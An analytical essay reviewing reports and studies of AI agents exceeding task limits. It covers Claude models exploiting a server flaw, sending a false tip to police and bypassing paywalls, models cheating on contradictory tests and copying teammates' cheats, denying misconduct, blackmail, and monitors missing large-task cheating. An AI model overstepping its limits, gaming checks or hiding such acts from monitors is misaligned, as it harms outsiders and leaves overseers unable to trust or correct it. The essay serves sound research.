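Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of case in which Claude models acted outside the limits of their tasks during tests and the company's own use. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

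In a form sent to a local police department about a homicide, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's findings, says most of the cases involved what the company calls persistence. When Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The cases Anthropic described in detail arose in ordinary work such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data. Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of them if the tasks had clearly stated which targets and actions were allowed. It adds that people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

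Better instructions would help, but nobody can list every limit, just as nobody can list everything a refrigerator must not do. Some of these limits were also fairly obvious without being in the instructions. An employee who has to collect some figures and finds that the website charges for them would understand that the owner doesn't want them taken for free. He would pay, or go back and ask. An agent that treats the fee as one more obstacle hasn't used the common sense that was supposed to make general-purpose AI less brittle.

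Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This protects outsiders during tests, but it can't be the remedy for customers, many of whom want an agent because it can use the web.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, mostly from public posts by users. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and only 6% as reward hacking, and rated 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people whose agents behaved well had little reason to post, so the collection can't show how common these behaviours are. It does suggest that agents annoy their users more often by doing too much than by gaming a score.

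### Misreading the intention or ignoring it

An agent may cheat because it misread what people wanted, or it may understand their intention and pursue the score anyway. Clearer instructions or better general knowledge can correct a misreading, and a more capable model should need less of both. Neither will help much if the agent already understands the intention, because the fault then lies in what its training rewarded.

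Zhong and colleagues varied the instructions to see how much they mattered. The looser versions told the agent to implement the description and not to modify the tests, and the loosest also told it to pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to shape its code to pass. In a separate experiment, the agent could end the task by asking for a person. These are the cheating rates on tasks with contradictory tests:

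| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | Short | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | Short | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | Large | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | Large | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to ask for a person | Large | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
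| Option to ask for a person | Large | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The fall from 92% to 1% fits well with the agent having misread the task. An agent told to pass tests, but not what to do if the tests are wrong, may reasonably treat them as the real requirement. Programmers do this too when a customer's tests contradict the customer's written request.

Misreading is a weaker explanation for cheating on the large tasks, since GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of them under the strict instructions. It may sometimes have missed the contradiction among the many files. But the option to ask for a person cut the cheating rate to 9%, which suggests that GPT-5 could often tell something was wrong and kept going because it had no easy way to stop. The option reduced cheating much less in Opus 4.1, so the same remedy won't suit every model.

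Models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence. AISI found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions before carrying them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Misreading the rules can't explain Sol's behaviour. Mythos Preview's is less clear, because a model that argues itself into an exception may wrongly come to believe that people would allow it.

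Other models wrote nothing about the cheating action. When AISI later asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic tested the two explanations by changing what a model had been told. The paper covers four occasions when Claude gained access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. In Jackson's terms, the designers had told it something false about the environment, and attacking a simulated target was what the exercise required.

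The researchers then edited one record of events to make it clearer that this was not a simulation. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. This is evidence that the model did not simply misread the situation, but it isn't conclusive, because the model acknowledged only a possibility of real harm and the exercise still called for an attack. In some of the incidents, Claude had tried to stop the task.

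Such serious cases seem to be rare in Anthropic's records. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, although an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. They were more common in an AISI test that deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Both sets of tests ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases.

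In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, some of which could see their teammates' earlier submissions. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated too. These agents could have reasonably inferred from the acceptance that the people in charge wanted this. But most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", which is hard to explain as an attempt to do what people wanted.

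Each explanation is therefore true of some cases. The evidence doesn't show how common each is, because most of the experiments cover a few models on tasks that invite cheating.

### Can developers train it away?

Optimists can point out that people can reduce cheating rates. A few sentences of instruction nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short tasks. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero on large tasks, though it also reduced honest performance somewhat. Two developers account for the seven lowest rates in Gray Swan's table, and other developers could presumably reach similar rates.

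Developers can also block behavior that training fails to prevent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, stops the action before it runs, and alerts a person. If much of the cheating comes from misunderstanding what people want, models that understand this better should cheat less without any special effort.

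Pessimists reply that these successes cover only the cases somebody thought to test. Strict instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating far less on large tasks than on short ones. Vaid found that cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem where they had no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports substantial progress on an earlier test in which models resorted to blackmail, but also describes new failures, such as altering records and hiding a change to a program.

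The measured rate of cheating is only a proxy for the actual rate. Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65% on large ones. Suppose a model cheats in ten runs out of 100, and a monitor catches six of them. If training removes exactly the kinds of cheating that the monitor catches, the measured rate falls from 6% to zero while the model still cheats in 4% of runs. Worse, penalising only detected cheating favours the kinds that the monitor misses.

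The optimists have the better evidence on the tasks people have measured, where the improvement is too large to dismiss. That improvement is weaker evidence about other tasks. Gray Swan's private items guard against models that have memorised the answers, but developers can still train on similar scenarios once a test is well known. They should, since users will meet similar scenarios, but this training gradually makes a low score less informative about situations that don't resemble the test.

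### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be cheating rates, tracked over several generations of models, on tasks that developers had not seen in advance. An independent group could write a new set of tasks every few months and run it on the newest model and its predecessors at the same time, so that differences between task sets would not be mistaken for differences between models. Some tasks would have contradictory tests. Others would have an unwritten limit that any sensible person would recognise, such as not touching a file that plainly belongs to another team.

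To tell whether the model misreads the task or pursues the score, the group could describe each shortcut to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether the client would accept it. If the model usually answers no but still takes the shortcut when it does the task, misreading is not the problem. The group could also state the limit in a random half of the runs and compare how often the model takes the shortcut with and without it.

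The sets would have to be much larger than today's. To tell a cheating rate of 4% from one of 2% with reasonable confidence, the group would need about 1,100 independent runs of each model. People would also have to inspect a random sample of the runs where the monitor found nothing, or the count would miss the best-hidden cheats.

If cheating fell about as fast on the new tasks as on the familiar ones with each generation of models, the optimists would be right that developers are teaching models to follow intentions. A drop only on the familiar tasks would mean that developers are closing loopholes one at a time.
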